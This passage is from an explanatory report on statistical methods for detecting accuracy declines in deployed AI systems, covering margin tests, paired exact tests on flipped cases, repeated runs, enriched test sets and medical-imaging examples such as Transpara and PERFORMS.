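- Inconclusive: the interval includes the minimum.

In Bhardwaj's example, the minimum success rate is 85%, and the agent succeeds in 90% of its runs at every sample size. The interval is about 79% to 96% after 50 runs and 83% to 94% after 100. Both intervals include 85%, so the verdict is inconclusive. After 200 runs, the lower end is just above 85%, and the agent passes.

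Bhardwaj gives a second rule with three verdicts, this one for comparing a new version with a baseline. The new version fails if the decline is statistically significant and the measured drop is at least as large as the smallest drop that matters. It passes if the decline is not significant and the test had enough power to detect a drop of that size. Any other result is inconclusive.

This second rule also requires a measured drop of at least three points, which stops large tests from failing a system over a trivial decline but makes real declines harder to detect. If accuracy has truly fallen by three points, the measured drop will be under three points about half the time. With 1,398 cases in each sample, the system would fail about 50% of the time, get an inconclusive result about 30% of the time and pass about 20% of the time. The paper claims that the chance of a fail equals the planned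 power, which would be 80%. An owner who wants that power would need to remove the requirement on the measured drop or set it well below three points.

A test with 80% power also misses one decline in five. Passing it is better evidence that accuracy has held than passing a small test, but there is still a considerable risk that accuracy has declined.

### Testing that the drop is smaller than a margin

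An owner who wants evidence of stability can use a *margin test*, which statisticians call a non-inferiority test. The owner assumes that accuracy has fallen by at least a stated margin and looks for evidence against that. In an ordinary significance test, the owner would assume no change and look for evidence of a decline. The system passes the margin test only if the lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is above the baseline minus the margin.

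A test's starting assumption affects what its result can show. Dolin and colleagues propose testing whether performance has dropped by more than a tolerable amount, and recommend the test for demonstrating sustained performance. But their test starts by assuming that the drop is tolerable, so if it finds nothing, the owner has again learned only that there was no strong evidence of a larger drop. Hong and colleagues reverse the test, so that a positive result supports replacing the old model.

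For the example system with a known 90% baseline and a three-point margin, the two rules compare as follows:

| Fresh cases | Passes under "no significant decline", still at 90% | Same rule, slid to 87% | Passes the margin test, still at 90% | Same test, slid to 87% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 72% | 20% | 5% |
| 300 | 95% | 47% | 46% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 9% | 91% | 5% |

With a small test set, most systems pass the first rule whether or not they have declined, and very few pass the margin test. The margin test therefore gives the set's owner a reason to add cases, while under the first rule a system passes more easily with fewer cases.

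In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) simulated this difference. The updated model scored 2.2 points lower on average than the old one, just beyond the 2-point tolerance. With 512 cases, a rule that released the update unless it detected harm released it 92.7% of the time, compared with 2.9% for a margin test. When they divided the work into 32 groups and made each group's test stricter to avoid false alarms, the first rule released the harmful update 99.7% of the time.

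The margin test needs large test sets. In their experiments with images of handwritten digits, it rejected every update, including one that improved average accuracy, because the test sets were too small. For the example system, showing with 80% power that accuracy has fallen by less than three points takes 722 cases if accuracy is still exactly 90%. The number rises to 1,667 if accuracy has slipped to 89% and to 6,834 if it has slipped to 88%, because the true accuracy is closer to the 87% limit.

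The owner has to choose the margin before seeing the result, and statistical methods cannot determine it. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, suggest asking what smallest difference would change a decision. For the example system, a three-point margin means accepting up to 300 extra errors a month. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) notes that researchers are still working out acceptable thresholds for many measures.

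The owner can run both tests on the same score, which gives a three-verdict rule with about a 5% error rate in each direction:

| Fresh cases | Significant decline from 90% | Inconclusive | Drop shown to be under 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 261 or fewer correct | 262 to 270 | 271 or more |
| 1,000 | 884 or fewer correct | 885 to 887 | 888 or more |

With 300 cases, even a score of 270, which matches the baseline exactly, is inconclusive. At about 1,218 cases, the size at which the ordinary test has 95% power, no score is inconclusive any longer. In larger sets, one score can support both verdicts. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* points out that a test for a difference and a test for equivalence can both succeed on the same data. If the example system gets 1,770 of 2,000 cases right, or 88.5%, its accuracy has very probably fallen, and very probably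 by less than three points.

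## Comparing two runs on the same cases

The sample sizes so far assume fresh cases for each test. After an update, the owner can instead run the old and new versions on the same fixed test set. A case that is hard for one version is usually hard for the other, so much of the random variation from the choice of cases cancels out. The number of cases this saves depends on the flip rate.

### Only the flips affect the difference

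In the earlier example, the system scored 900 out of 1,000 before an update and 870 after it. Sorting each case by both results gives a two-by-two table:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 840 | 60 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 870 | 130 | 1,000 |

Call the 60 cases that went from right to wrong *losses*, and the 30 that went from wrong to right *gains*. The old score is (840 + 60) ÷ 1,000 and the new one is (840 + 30) ÷ 1,000. Subtracting one from the other removes the 840 cases that both versions got right. With b losses and c gains among n cases, the measured drop is

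(b − c) ÷ n

The drop here is 30 ÷ 1,000, or three percentage points. It would be the same if both versions had got all of the other 910 cases right, or all of them wrong.

### The exact test

If the update has not changed accuracy, a flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss. The flips then behave like tosses of a fair coin, and the owner can calculate how often chance alone would produce so many losses. With m flips, the probability of b or more losses is

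P(b or more losses) = [C(m, b) + C(m, b + 1) + … + C(m, m)] ÷ 2^m

C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the m flips are losses. For 60 losses in 90 flips, the spreadsheet formula 1-BINOM.DIST(59,90,0.5,TRUE) gives a probability of about 0.1%, which is the test's *p-value*. This is well below 5%, so the test signals a decline.

The statistician Quinn McNemar described the idea in 1947, with approximate rather than exact probabilities. Kübler and colleagues at Amazon recommend the exact version for detecting declines in language models. Their test is one-sided, counting only an excess of losses as evidence of a decline.

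The owner can also work out in advance how many losses will trigger the alarm:

| Flips | Losses needed for an alarm | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or fewer | No alarm possible | 0% |
| 5 | 5 | 3.1% |
| 10 | 9 | 1.1% |
| 20 | 15 | 2.1% |
| 30 | 20 | 4.9% |
| 50 | 32 | 3.2% |
| 90 | 54 | 3.7% |

This table does not include the size of the test set. Nine losses and one gain are equally strong evidence of a decline whether the set has 200 cases or 20,000, although accuracy drops by 4 percentage points in the smaller set and 0.04 in the larger one.

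The two scores alone are not enough for this test, because they do not show which cases flipped. A fall from 900 to 870 could come from 30 losses and no gains, which has a p-value of about one in a billion, or from 115 losses and 85 gains, which has a p-value of 2%. The owner therefore has to store the result of every case in every run.

### How many cases the comparison needs

To plan the test, the owner needs the drop to detect, δ, and the expected flip rate, ψ. A formula that R. J. Connor published in 1987 gives the number of cases:

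n = (zα√ψ + zβ√(ψ − δ²))² ÷ δ²

As before, zα is 1.645 for a 5% false-alarm rate and zβ is 0.842 for 80% power. The square roots are standard deviations of a score that is 1 for each loss, −1 for each gain and 0 for every other case. The average score is the drop, δ. The average squared score is the flip rate, ψ, since 1 and −1 both have a square of 1. The variance of the score is the average square minus the square of the average, which is ψ − δ², or ψ if accuracy has not changed.

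| Flip rate | 1-point drop | 2-point drop | 3-point drop | 5-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1,853 | 462 | 204 | Impossible |
| 5% | 3,090 | 771 | 342 | 122 |
| 10% | 6,181 | 1,544 | 685 | 246 |
| 20% | 12,363 | 3,090 | 1,372 | 493 |

When accuracy falls from 90% to 87%, the flip rate is at least 3%. If it is exactly 3%, every flip is a loss and the test takes 204 cases. At a 10% flip rate, 6.5% of cases are losses and 3.5% are gains. The gains offset some of the losses, so the test takes 685 cases.

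At a 20% flip rate, running both versions on the same cases no longer reduces the sample size. The test takes 1,372 cases, while separate samples take 1,396 each. If the two versions' errors were unrelated, the flip rate would be

0.90 × 0.13 + 0.10 × 0.87 = 20.4%

A flip rate near 20% therefore means that the old version's errors barely help predict which cases the new version will get wrong. Using the same cases still halves the expert work, because both runs need only one set of answers.

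As with fresh cases, the exact test takes somewhat more cases than the formula gives. With 685 cases and a 10% flip rate, it has about 77% power, and reaching 80% takes about 740 cases. If every flip is a loss, the exact test takes 223 cases instead of the formula's 204.

The owner seldom knows the flip rate before the update. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models and found that, for models of similar accuracy, the variance of the paired difference is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is one model's accuracy. At 90% accuracy, this rule of thumb suggests a flip rate of about 9%, for which Connor's formula gives 617 cases. The flip rate is likely to be lower between two versions of one system than between two different models. When Kübler and colleagues compressed a model with 42% accuracy, most versions had flip rates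 between 4% and 13%, below the 24% that Wang's rule predicts.

A safer approach is to run both versions on part of the set and count the flips, without looking at how many are losses. The owner can then use that count to decide how many more cases to run. This does not raise the false-alarm rate, because the exact test treats the number of flips as fixed and measures only how they divide into losses and gains.

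### A deployment check with 300 and 600 cases

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) applies Connor's formula to the decision whether to replace a model with a retrained one, and simulates the procedure on 13 data streams. The new model first receives a fifth of the incoming cases, until 300 of them have known answers. It then receives all incoming cases until another 600 have known answers, while the old model runs in the background for comparison. The new model stays if the number of its wins over the old one, minus its losses, is at least the square root of the number of flips.

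That threshold is one standard deviation, so zα is 1 instead of 1.645. If the two models are equally accurate, the new one passes about 16% of the time. The paper calls this a threshold on evidence and does not present it as a conventional significance test. The following table compares the differences that the paper lists as detectable with those at a 5% false-alarm rate, both at 80% power:

| Cases | Flip rate | Detectable difference at 16% | Detectable difference at 5% |
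|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5% | 2.4 points | 3.2 points |
| 300 | 10% | 3.4 points | 4.5 points |
| 300 | 20% | 4.7 points | 6.4 points |
| 600 | 5% | 1.7 points | 2.3 points |
| 600 | 10% | 2.4 points | 3.2 points |
| 600 | 20% | 3.4 points | 4.5 points |

At a 10% flip rate, 600 cases are enough to detect a three-point difference with the looser threshold, but not with the usual 5% threshold. Sadeghian and colleagues did not record the flip rates in their simulations, so they cannot tell which row applied.

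The calculation also covers only the decision to keep the new model, which is made once, after the 600 cases. A separate rule withdraws the new model if its score falls too far below the old one's. That rule is checked several times along the way and has no stated error rate. An owner who uses the 300-case or 600-case figure for an alarm would have to accept a false alarm after about one in six harmless updates, or use the right-hand column instead.

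### How small a drop a very large set can detect

Kübler and colleagues tested the paired comparison on a much larger set of 25,282 cases from six public collections of questions. They wanted to know whether making a language model cheaper to run had made it less accurate. Their main test model, Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B, got 42.4% of the cases right.

The first four changes tested should have been harmless: running the same command again, switching to different serving software, using one processor instead of eight, and using an older type of processor. Even with the temperature set to zero, between 1.3% and 2.8% of cases flipped. Losses and gains nearly balanced. Switching to one processor, for example, produced 302 losses and 305 gains. None of the four changes produced a significant decline.

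When the researchers repeated the same command, 328 of the 331 flips were in the 5,000 mathematics problems, and four of the six collections had none. The flip rate on one kind of work may therefore be a very poor estimate of the rate on another.

They then compressed the model in several ways. One method used a lower precision both to store the model's working memory of the text and to do part of the calculation. It caused 1,241 losses and 1,042 gains, a drop of 0.79 points. The exact test gives a p-value of about 0.002%. If the two scores had come from separate samples, the p-value would have been about 4%.

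Another compressed version flipped almost as many cases, but its accuracy barely changed because 1,106 gains offset its 1,095 losses. An alarm based only on the flip rate would have treated the two versions almost identically. A high flip rate shows that a change affected the outputs, but it takes an excess of losses over gains to show that the change made them worse.

The researchers also tested a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, on 20,282 cases, after dropping the mathematics problems because of a scoring fault. The same compression of working memory caused 453 losses and 395 gains, so accuracy fell by 0.29 points. They call this drop significant too, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

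One reason is that they ran three tests on each version:

- The *pooled test* adds up the flips from all the collections and applies the exact test once. It works best when a change affects all kinds of question.
- The *max drop test* takes the collection with the strongest sign of decline and compares it with the strongest sign that chance would produce in simulations. It works best when a change affects only one collection.
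- *Fisher's method* combines the p-values from the separate collections and falls between the other two.

The researchers flag a version if any of the three p-values is below 5%. The false-alarm rate for this rule could be as high as 15%, although it should be lower because the tests overlap. For the 0.29-point drop, the p-values were 2.5%, 4.6% and 7.6%. To guarantee an overall false-alarm rate of at most 5%, each test would need a limit of about 1.7%, and all three p-values were above that.

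The rule also flags a milder compression of the smaller model, which lowered overall accuracy by only 0.11 points. Most of the evidence came from one collection of 1,192 science questions, with 17 losses and 4 gains. The compression could have made the model worse at this kind of question. But the researchers compared 17 versions, so some results like this would be likely even if every version were harmless.

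Although the 0.29-point drop was significant, a set of 20,282 cases would detect a drop of that size less than 80% of the time. At the flip rate observed for that drop, Connor's formula gives about 31,600 cases for 80% power. For the 0.79-point drop, it gives about 9,000. Few owners have that many known-answer cases, and few would reverse an update over a drop of 0.29 points, which in the example system would mean 29 extra errors a month.

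### These cases or all cases like them

A comparison on a fixed test set can show whether the system has changed on these particular cases, or whether its accuracy has fallen on all the cases they represent. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for NIST. They call accuracy on the fixed questions *benchmark accuracy* and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions *generalized accuracy*.

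Suppose a deterministic system has 12 losses and 6 gains on a set of 300 cases after an update. Its accuracy on these cases has certainly fallen by two points. No statistical test is needed to show this, because running the set again would give the same result. But a different set of 300 cases might have had 6 losses and 12 gains. The exact test gives a p-value of 12%, so the result is only weak evidence that accuracy has fallen on cases in general.

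Whether the results need to generalise beyond the test set depends on the decision. An engineer looking for a fault wants to know which cases broke, and a single loss may be enough to find it. If the set includes every form that an office processes, there are no other cases to generalise to. But an owner deciding whether to keep an update for 10,000 cases a month needs to know how it performs on cases outside the set.

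The exact test applies to that broader question only if the cases are a random sample of the work. If someone picked the cases by hand, the p-value applies to a hypothetical population of cases that the same person might have picked. If the incoming work has changed since the owner drew the sample, the result applies to the old work.

A more precise comparison doesn't solve this problem. Sadeghian and colleagues assigned cases to the new model in a way that made its measured accuracy 2.3 times as precise, but this did not improve the results on a stream of electricity-price data. They explain that 300 cases can give a precise estimate for a short period that does not resemble the next 10,000 cases.

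### When outputs vary from run to run

If a system's answers vary, a case can flip even though nothing has changed. Let p be the probability that the old version gets a certain case right, and q the probability that the new version does. If each version runs once, the case flips with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The terms p(1 − p) and q(1 − q) come from variation between runs, and only (p − q)² comes from a difference between the versions. The flip rate averaged over all cases is therefore the sum of a part due to variation between runs and a part due to the update.

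The owner can measure how much of the flip rate comes from variation between runs by running the old version twice and counting the flips. Suppose the example system always gets 85% of cases right, always gets 5% wrong, and gets the other 10% right half the time. Its accuracy is 90%, and 5% of cases flip between two runs of the same version. An update then breaks 3% of the cases, all from the 85% it always got right. Accuracy falls to 87%, and the flip rate between the old and new versions is 8%.

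Running each case several times and averaging the results reduces the part due to repeat runs. Let w be the flip rate between two runs of the same version, here 5%, and s the part of the flip rate due to the update, here 3%. If the update leaves the run-to-run variation unchanged, then with R runs of each version on each of n cases, the variance of the measured drop is

(s − δ² + w ÷ R) ÷ n

This is the variance for the question about all cases like these. For the question about these particular cases, the differences between cases are no longer a source of error, and the variance is only w ÷ (R × n). The table shows both, as standard deviations for a set of 300 cases, along with the number of cases needed to detect the three-point drop on all cases like these:

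| Runs of each version per case | Standard deviation, these 300 cases | Standard deviation, all cases like them | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 points | 1.6 points | 548 |
| 2 | 0.9 points | 1.3 points | 376 |
| 5 | 0.6 points | 1.1 points | 273 |
| 10 | 0.4 points | 1.1 points | 239 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.0 points | 204 |

With enough repeats, the owner can learn exactly how the update affected these 300 cases. For all cases like them, repeats can reduce the number of cases needed from 548 to no fewer than 204, and only new cases can reduce the remaining uncertainty. If the system is deterministic, w is zero and repeats add nothing.

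Repeats help much less when measuring a single version's accuracy than when comparing two versions. Most of the uncertainty about a single version's accuracy comes from how many hard cases happen to be in the set, which repeats can't change. For the example system before the update, unlimited repeats would narrow the margin of error for its accuracy by only 15%. They would narrow the margin for the comparison between versions by 39%, because the difficulty that the versions share has already cancelled out.

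Measurements on real models show the same contrast. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems, using two versions of the instructions. On average, a model's result was the same in all five runs for about 80% of the problems. Unlimited repeats would have narrowed the margin of error by 14% for the median model's score and by 23% at most. The researchers used a single low temperature, and they warn that repeats could help more at higher temperatures or with more problems of middling difficulty.

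Wang studied differences between pairs of models and found that the variation between runs was usually larger than the variation between cases. One of his examples is models that solve about half of HumanEval's 164 programming problems. If the analysis treats their scores as separate samples, a difference has to reach about 11 points to be significant in a two-sided test at the 5% level. Either pairing the cases or averaging repeated runs lowers this to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Which variation is larger depends on temperature. On another set of programming questions, the variation between runs was larger than the variation between cases at a temperature of 0.8 but smaller at 0.2.

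### Repeats or new cases

For a given number of runs, new cases are always at least as good as repeats, because they reduce both the variation between cases and the variation between repeated answers to the same case. An owner who has unused cases with known answers should run those before repeating any. Repeats become worthwhile when each new case needs an expensive expert answer.

Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the number of repeats that makes a single score as precise as possible for the money. Adapted to a comparison of two versions, it becomes

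R = √[(w ÷ (s − δ²)) × (cost of a new case ÷ (2 × cost of a run))]

The 2 accounts for each repeat running both versions. If an expert answer costs 100 times as much as a run, the example system should run each version about nine times per case. The exact number matters little because the first few repeats provide most of the benefit.

Repeats also change how the owner has to analyse the results. Kübler and colleagues point out that treating ten runs of 300 cases as 3,000 cases can make any imbalance look significant. For the deterministic system with 12 losses and 6 gains, ten identical runs would give 120 losses and 60 gains, and the p-value would fall from 12% to less than 0.001% without any new information.

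Zhou and colleagues measured the size of this mistake for single scores. When they pooled all the runs, the typical margin of error was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the 99 problems they tested. With a correct analysis, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in their ranking were too close to tell apart.

The owner should instead average the runs of each case first. If the old version gets a case right in nine runs out of ten and the new version in six, the difference for that case is 0.3. The coin-toss calculation no longer applies, because the differences aren't all 1, 0 or −1, but Kübler and colleagues describe a *permutation test* that uses the same idea:

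1. Calculate the difference for every case and take the average.
2. Reverse the sign of each difference at random, with a probability of one half, and take the average again.
3. Repeat the second step many times, for example 10,000.
4. Count how many of the random averages are at least as large as the real one. Add 1 to this count and divide by the number of repetitions plus 1 to get the p-value.

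They used this test on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, with 24 runs per question. A simple rerun raised the score by 0.47 points, and the test did not flag it. When they limited how much text the model could handle at once, the score fell by seven points, and the test gave a p-value of about 0.001%, the lowest possible with 100,000 repetitions.

Averaging repeated runs removes only the variation between them. If the owner also rewords the prompt when switching to the new version, every repeat with that version includes the effect of the new wording. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats prompt wording, temperature and the choice of model as separate sources of variation. To measure the effect of a new model version, the owner should therefore keep the prompt, settings and scoring method the same in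 both runs.

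## Which cases to put in the set

The sample sizes so far give every case the same weight. In some kinds of work, rare cases matter far more than the rest, and a test set that mirrors the live work contains very few of them. In breast screening, for example, fewer than one examination in a hundred involves a cancer. A system that called every mammogram normal would be more than 99% accurate but would miss every cancer.

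Testers therefore measure accuracy separately on positive cases, such as mammograms of women with cancer, and on negative ones. *Sensitivity* is the share of positive cases that the system gets right, and *specificity* is the share of negative cases that it gets right. *Prevalence*, written π, is the share of all cases that are positive. Together they determine the total:

accuracy = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × specificity

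At 1% prevalence, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 87% lowers total accuracy by only 0.03 points.

Total accuracy can fall even when a system finds more of the positive cases. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of Transpara, a commercial system that scores mammography examinations from 1 to 10, on 117,709 Norwegian examinations. Radiologists found 737 cancers at screening, and another 200 came to light in the two years after an examination. If only a score of 10 counts as positive, the older version flagged 732 of the 937 cancers and the newer one flagged 778, an increase of 46. But the newer version also flagged 596 more examinations without cancer, so total accuracy fell from 90.3% to 89.8%.

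### Adding positive cases on purpose

Only positive cases count towards sensitivity, so the sample sizes apply to them alone. Against a known baseline, detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 87% takes about 670 positive cases. An unselected set would have to be much larger to contain that many:

total cases = positive cases needed ÷ prevalence

At 10% prevalence the total is 6,700 cases, and at 1% it is 67,000. A system that handles 10,000 cases a month would take nearly seven months to handle that many. Experts would also have to determine the correct answers for more than 66,000 negative cases, which aren't used to measure sensitivity.

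The alternative is *enrichment*, which means including a larger share of positive cases than occurs in live work. With 1,340 cases, 670 positive and 670 negative, the owner can detect a three-point fall from 90% in either sensitivity or specificity.

When two versions run on the same cases, the number of positives needed depends on how often their results flip between versions. In the Norwegian data, 9.4% of the cancers found at screening moved into or out of the top score between versions, compared with 23.5% of the interval cancers. At those rates, detecting a three-point drop would take about 640 cancers found at screening or about 1,610 interval cancers.

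The total score on an enriched set does not measure live accuracy. Suppose half the cases in the set are positive, sensitivity is 80% and specificity is 95%. The system scores 87.5% on the set, but at 1% prevalence its live accuracy is 94.85%. The share of flagged cases that are actually positive changes more, from 94% in the set to 14% in live use.

*Reweighting* corrects this. The owner calculates accuracy separately for each group of cases, multiplies it by that group's share of live work and adds up the results. This also works for groups other than positives and negatives, but reweighting makes the total less precise. Suppose handwritten claims are 10% of live work and 50% of a 1,000-case set, and accuracy is 90% on both handwritten and typed claims. The reweighted total is only as precise as a score on about 610 randomly chosen cases, but the owner has 500 handwritten claims to test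 instead of about 100.

### Cases that are easy to collect

Reweighting gives the right answer only if the cases in each group are a random sample of that group. The easiest positives to collect are those somebody has already found, and these may be easier than average to detect. The older version of Transpara gave its top score to 87% of the cancers found at screening but to only 45% of the interval cancers. A set containing only cancers found at screening would put its sensitivity at 87%, instead of 78% for both types together. The lower figure somewhat understates the system's performance, because many interval cancers cannot be seen on the earlier image. Earlier research cited in the Norwegian paper classed only about 20–30% of them as missed.

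Past failures are also easy to collect, because people have already noticed them. A set with too many of them favours any new version that makes different mistakes. Suppose that before the update with 60 losses and 30 gains, the owner of the example system had built a set from all 100 failures and a random 100 of the 900 successes. The old version would score 50% on it. The update would fix 30 of the failures and break about seven of the successes, raising the score to about 62%, although accuracy had fallen from 90% to 87%. Reweighting the successes to 90% and the failures to 10% gives the correct figure of 87%.

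### PERFORMS, an enriched set for breast screening

British breast screening already had an enriched collection of cases with known answers. The PERFORMS scheme uses sets of 60 difficult cases to test the people who read mammograms for the National Health Service. *Keeping AI on track* (Taib, James and colleagues, 2025) used ten of these sets to compare two consecutive versions of a commercial AI system, Lunit Insight MMG, with each other and with more than 1,200 human readers.

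*The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) describes the same 600 cases in more detail. The scheme's organisers and a panel of experienced radiologists chose them from images that screening centres had contributed. Biopsy results or a normal follow-up after three years established the correct answers. Of the 1,200 breasts, 318 (27%) contained cancer. Lunit funded this second study but, according to the paper, had no part in producing it.

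The two versions performed almost identically. Specificity was 87.4% for the older version and 88.2% for the newer one, compared with 79.0% for the average human reader. The newer version found 88.7% of the cancers. The second study reports that what appears to be the older version found 87.5%, or 287 of 328. The difference is about four cancers and was not statistically significant.

This comparison would have detected a bad update, but it could easily have missed a gradual decline. With 328 cancers, the smallest detectable drop in sensitivity is 4.3 percentage points at a flip rate of 10%, and 3.1 points even at a flip rate of 5%. Taib and colleagues planned their comparison of AI with human readers around a much larger difference, equivalent to a rise in missed cancers from 10% to 28%.

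The scoring rule also affected the results. When a reader had to mark the cancer in the right place, instead of just flagging the right breast, average human sensitivity fell from 87.5% to 83.2%, and the AI system's fell from 88.7% to 87.5%. An owner who changes such a rule between runs could mistake its effect for a change in the system.

Researchers have not yet established how well a small, difficult set can replace a large one. Professor Yan Chen, who worked on both PERFORMS studies, said in a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that her team planned to study how useful such sets are compared with large datasets.

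### How many cases each group needs

A set that is large enough overall may still have very few cases in some groups. In the PERFORMS sets, one manufacturer's machines imaged only 22 of the 1,200 breasts, and only 13 of the 328 cancers appeared as well-defined masses. Missing one more of those 13 cancers would lower sensitivity for that group by nearly eight percentage points.

An AI system's performance can differ meaningfully between imaging devices. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* tested an algorithm on images from three devices. Giving each device its own threshold reduced the number of mammograms the algorithm flagged by nearly a third and improved screening performance.

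To detect a decline in a particular group, the owner needs as many cases from that group as a separate test would take. With five groups and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23%. Lowering the rate to 1% for each group brings the overall chance back to about 5%, but takes more cases:

| Fall in a group's accuracy | Cases per group, 5% false-alarm rate | Five groups | Cases per group, 1% false-alarm rate | Five groups |
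|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | 69 | 345 | 108 | 540 |
| 90% to 85% | 253 | 1,265 | 399 | 1,995 |
| 90% to 87% | 670 | 3,350 | 1,070 | 5,350 |

Few owners can test enough cases to detect a three-point drop in accuracy in every group. A more realistic plan is to aim to detect a three-point drop overall and accept that only larger drops will be detectable within each group. The threshold for each group can depend on how much harm its errors do.

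### The Challenge Dataset

Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues made an early proposal for medical AI in a preprint, *The Challenge Dataset* (2022), which described how a hospital could build a small local test set before buying a system. They tried the method on software that sorts chest X-rays into normal and abnormal. The software's developer had reported a sensitivity of 96%. For each type of case, they set the lowest performance they would accept and calculated how many images they would need to detect a shortfall with 80% power and a 5% error rate.

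| Type of case | Lowest acceptable performance | Minimum number of images | Images used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 85% | 136 | 250 |
| Critical findings | 80% | 40 | 40 |
| Features that could mislead the system | 80% | 40 | 40 |
| Unusual findings | 70% | 19 | 20 |
| A single finding | 70% | 19 | 20 |
| Poor image quality | 60% | 20 | 40 |

The 410 images were about 1% of the site's annual total. The paper suggests collecting such cases by asking radiologists to flag them as they work or by searching old reports.

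Sanayei and colleagues tested four classifiers and reported that sensitivity was 20.7 points below the developer's figure and specificity 10.5 points below. The gap in sensitivity was 43.4 points for critical findings, so the software missed nearly half of them. For unusual findings, the gap was 45.9 points (confidence interval 23.1 to 68.7).

That interval is wide because the group had only 20 images, enough to reveal a severe weakness but too few to reveal a smaller decline. At a 95% baseline, a check of 20 new cases raises an alarm only if there are at least four errors, and it has 80% power only if accuracy falls to about 74%. The paper therefore adds a step that does not depend on sample size, in which a radiologist examines each failure. In this trial, the failures included a missed case of air leaking into the centre of the chest, which can be dangerous.

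The study evaluated systems before deployment and did not rerun the set over time. But its design also suits repeated runs of a fixed test set, as long as the owner reweights the total and does not rely on the small groups to detect small declines.

### A decline that only a broader suite revealed

A test set can also miss a decline because it leaves out the kind of work that has got worse. Anthropic described a possible example in April 2026. It had added a line to Claude Code's instructions to the model, limiting the text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing and a set of evaluations showed no decline, and Anthropic released the change on 16 April.

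After users complained about quality, Anthropic's engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations to measure each line's effect. One evaluation showed that one of the lines caused a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed that line in its 20 April release.

Anthropic does not say whether the original evaluations had too few cases to detect a drop of 3%. It gives no case numbers and mentions only that the later suite was broader. The first suite may have lacked the kind of task that the limit harmed, in which case adding more cases like those already in it would not have helped. The company also says that the line was harmful in combination with other changes to the instructions.

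A broad suite also produces more false alarms. With 20 independent evaluations, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Anthropic does not report how many evaluations it ran or whether the drop was statistically significant. The drop appeared in two models, so it is less likely to be due to chance, although both models may have been tested on the same tasks. Anthropic now plans to run a broad suite on each model for every change to these instructions and to release riskier changes gradually.

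### Why borderline cases reveal small changes

Within each group, the cases that the system only just gets right are more useful than the others. A small change in the system is much more likely to affect its results on these cases, and rarely affects its results on cases that are very easy or far too hard for it.

Suppose an update multiplies the odds of a correct answer (the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong) by 0.6 on every case. The table shows the effect on cases of different difficulty, and how many fresh cases of each type the owner would need to detect the change with the usual 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power.

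| Chance of a correct answer before | After | Drop in points | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98.3% | 0.7 | 1,710 |
| 90% | 84.4% | 5.6 | 202 |
| 50% | 37.5% | 12.5 | 97 |
| 10% | 6.3% | 3.8 | 346 |
| 1% | 0.6% | 0.4 | 3,312 |

Detecting this change takes about 18 times as many cases when the system gets them right 99% of the time as when it gets them right half the time.

Borderline cases are also the most useful when two versions run on the same cases, because only flips affect the exact test. For sets meant only to detect declines, Kübler and colleagues therefore recommend removing cases that are unlikely to flip.

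### Cutting MMLU-Pro almost in half

They tested this advice on MMLU-Pro, a collection of 12,032 exam-style questions, again using Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the model ten times at a temperature of 0.3 instead of the usual zero, which added enough randomness to flip the result on about 20% of the questions each time. They proposed dropping the 5,604 questions that the model got right in all ten runs or wrong in all ten.

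They then compared the original model with two compressed versions, on the full set and on the reduced one:

| Compressed version | Flips in the full set | Flips in the reduced set | Share of flips kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower precision for the model's working memory | 1,864 of 12,032 (15.5%) | 1,662 of 6,807 (24.4%) | 89% |
| Model's numbers stored in four bits | 2,472 of 12,032 (20.5%) | 2,116 of 6,807 (31.1%) | 86% |

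The reduced set kept most of the flips with 57% of the questions. Its size in the results is 6,807, but removing 5,604 of the 12,032 questions, as described, would leave 6,428. The published percentages match 6,807. Using 6,428 would raise the first version's flip rate from 24.4% to 25.9%, so the discrepancy barely affects the conclusion.

The saving is smaller than the cut in questions suggests, because the cut also removed some flips. The owner would need about 7,600 questions of the kind that remained to get as many flips as the full set did for the first version. Finding those questions takes ten runs of the full set, or 120,320 answers, while each later test saves between 5,200 and 5,600 answers. Screening therefore reduces total computation only after more than 20 tests, so it suits a laboratory comparing many compressed versions better than an office with four updates a year.

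An owner can find stable cases without knowing the correct answers. If ten runs with added randomness all produce the same output, the system is either right every time or wrong every time. The owner can therefore screen live cases before any expert sees them, and pay experts mainly to answer the cases whose outputs vary. This can save much of the experts' time, which costs most owners more than computing.

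This method works only if the owner can adjust the system's randomness. If the system gives a score, the owner can choose cases that score close to the decision threshold. Earlier research cited by Kübler and colleagues found that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions were likely to flip when it gave its top two answers similar probabilities.

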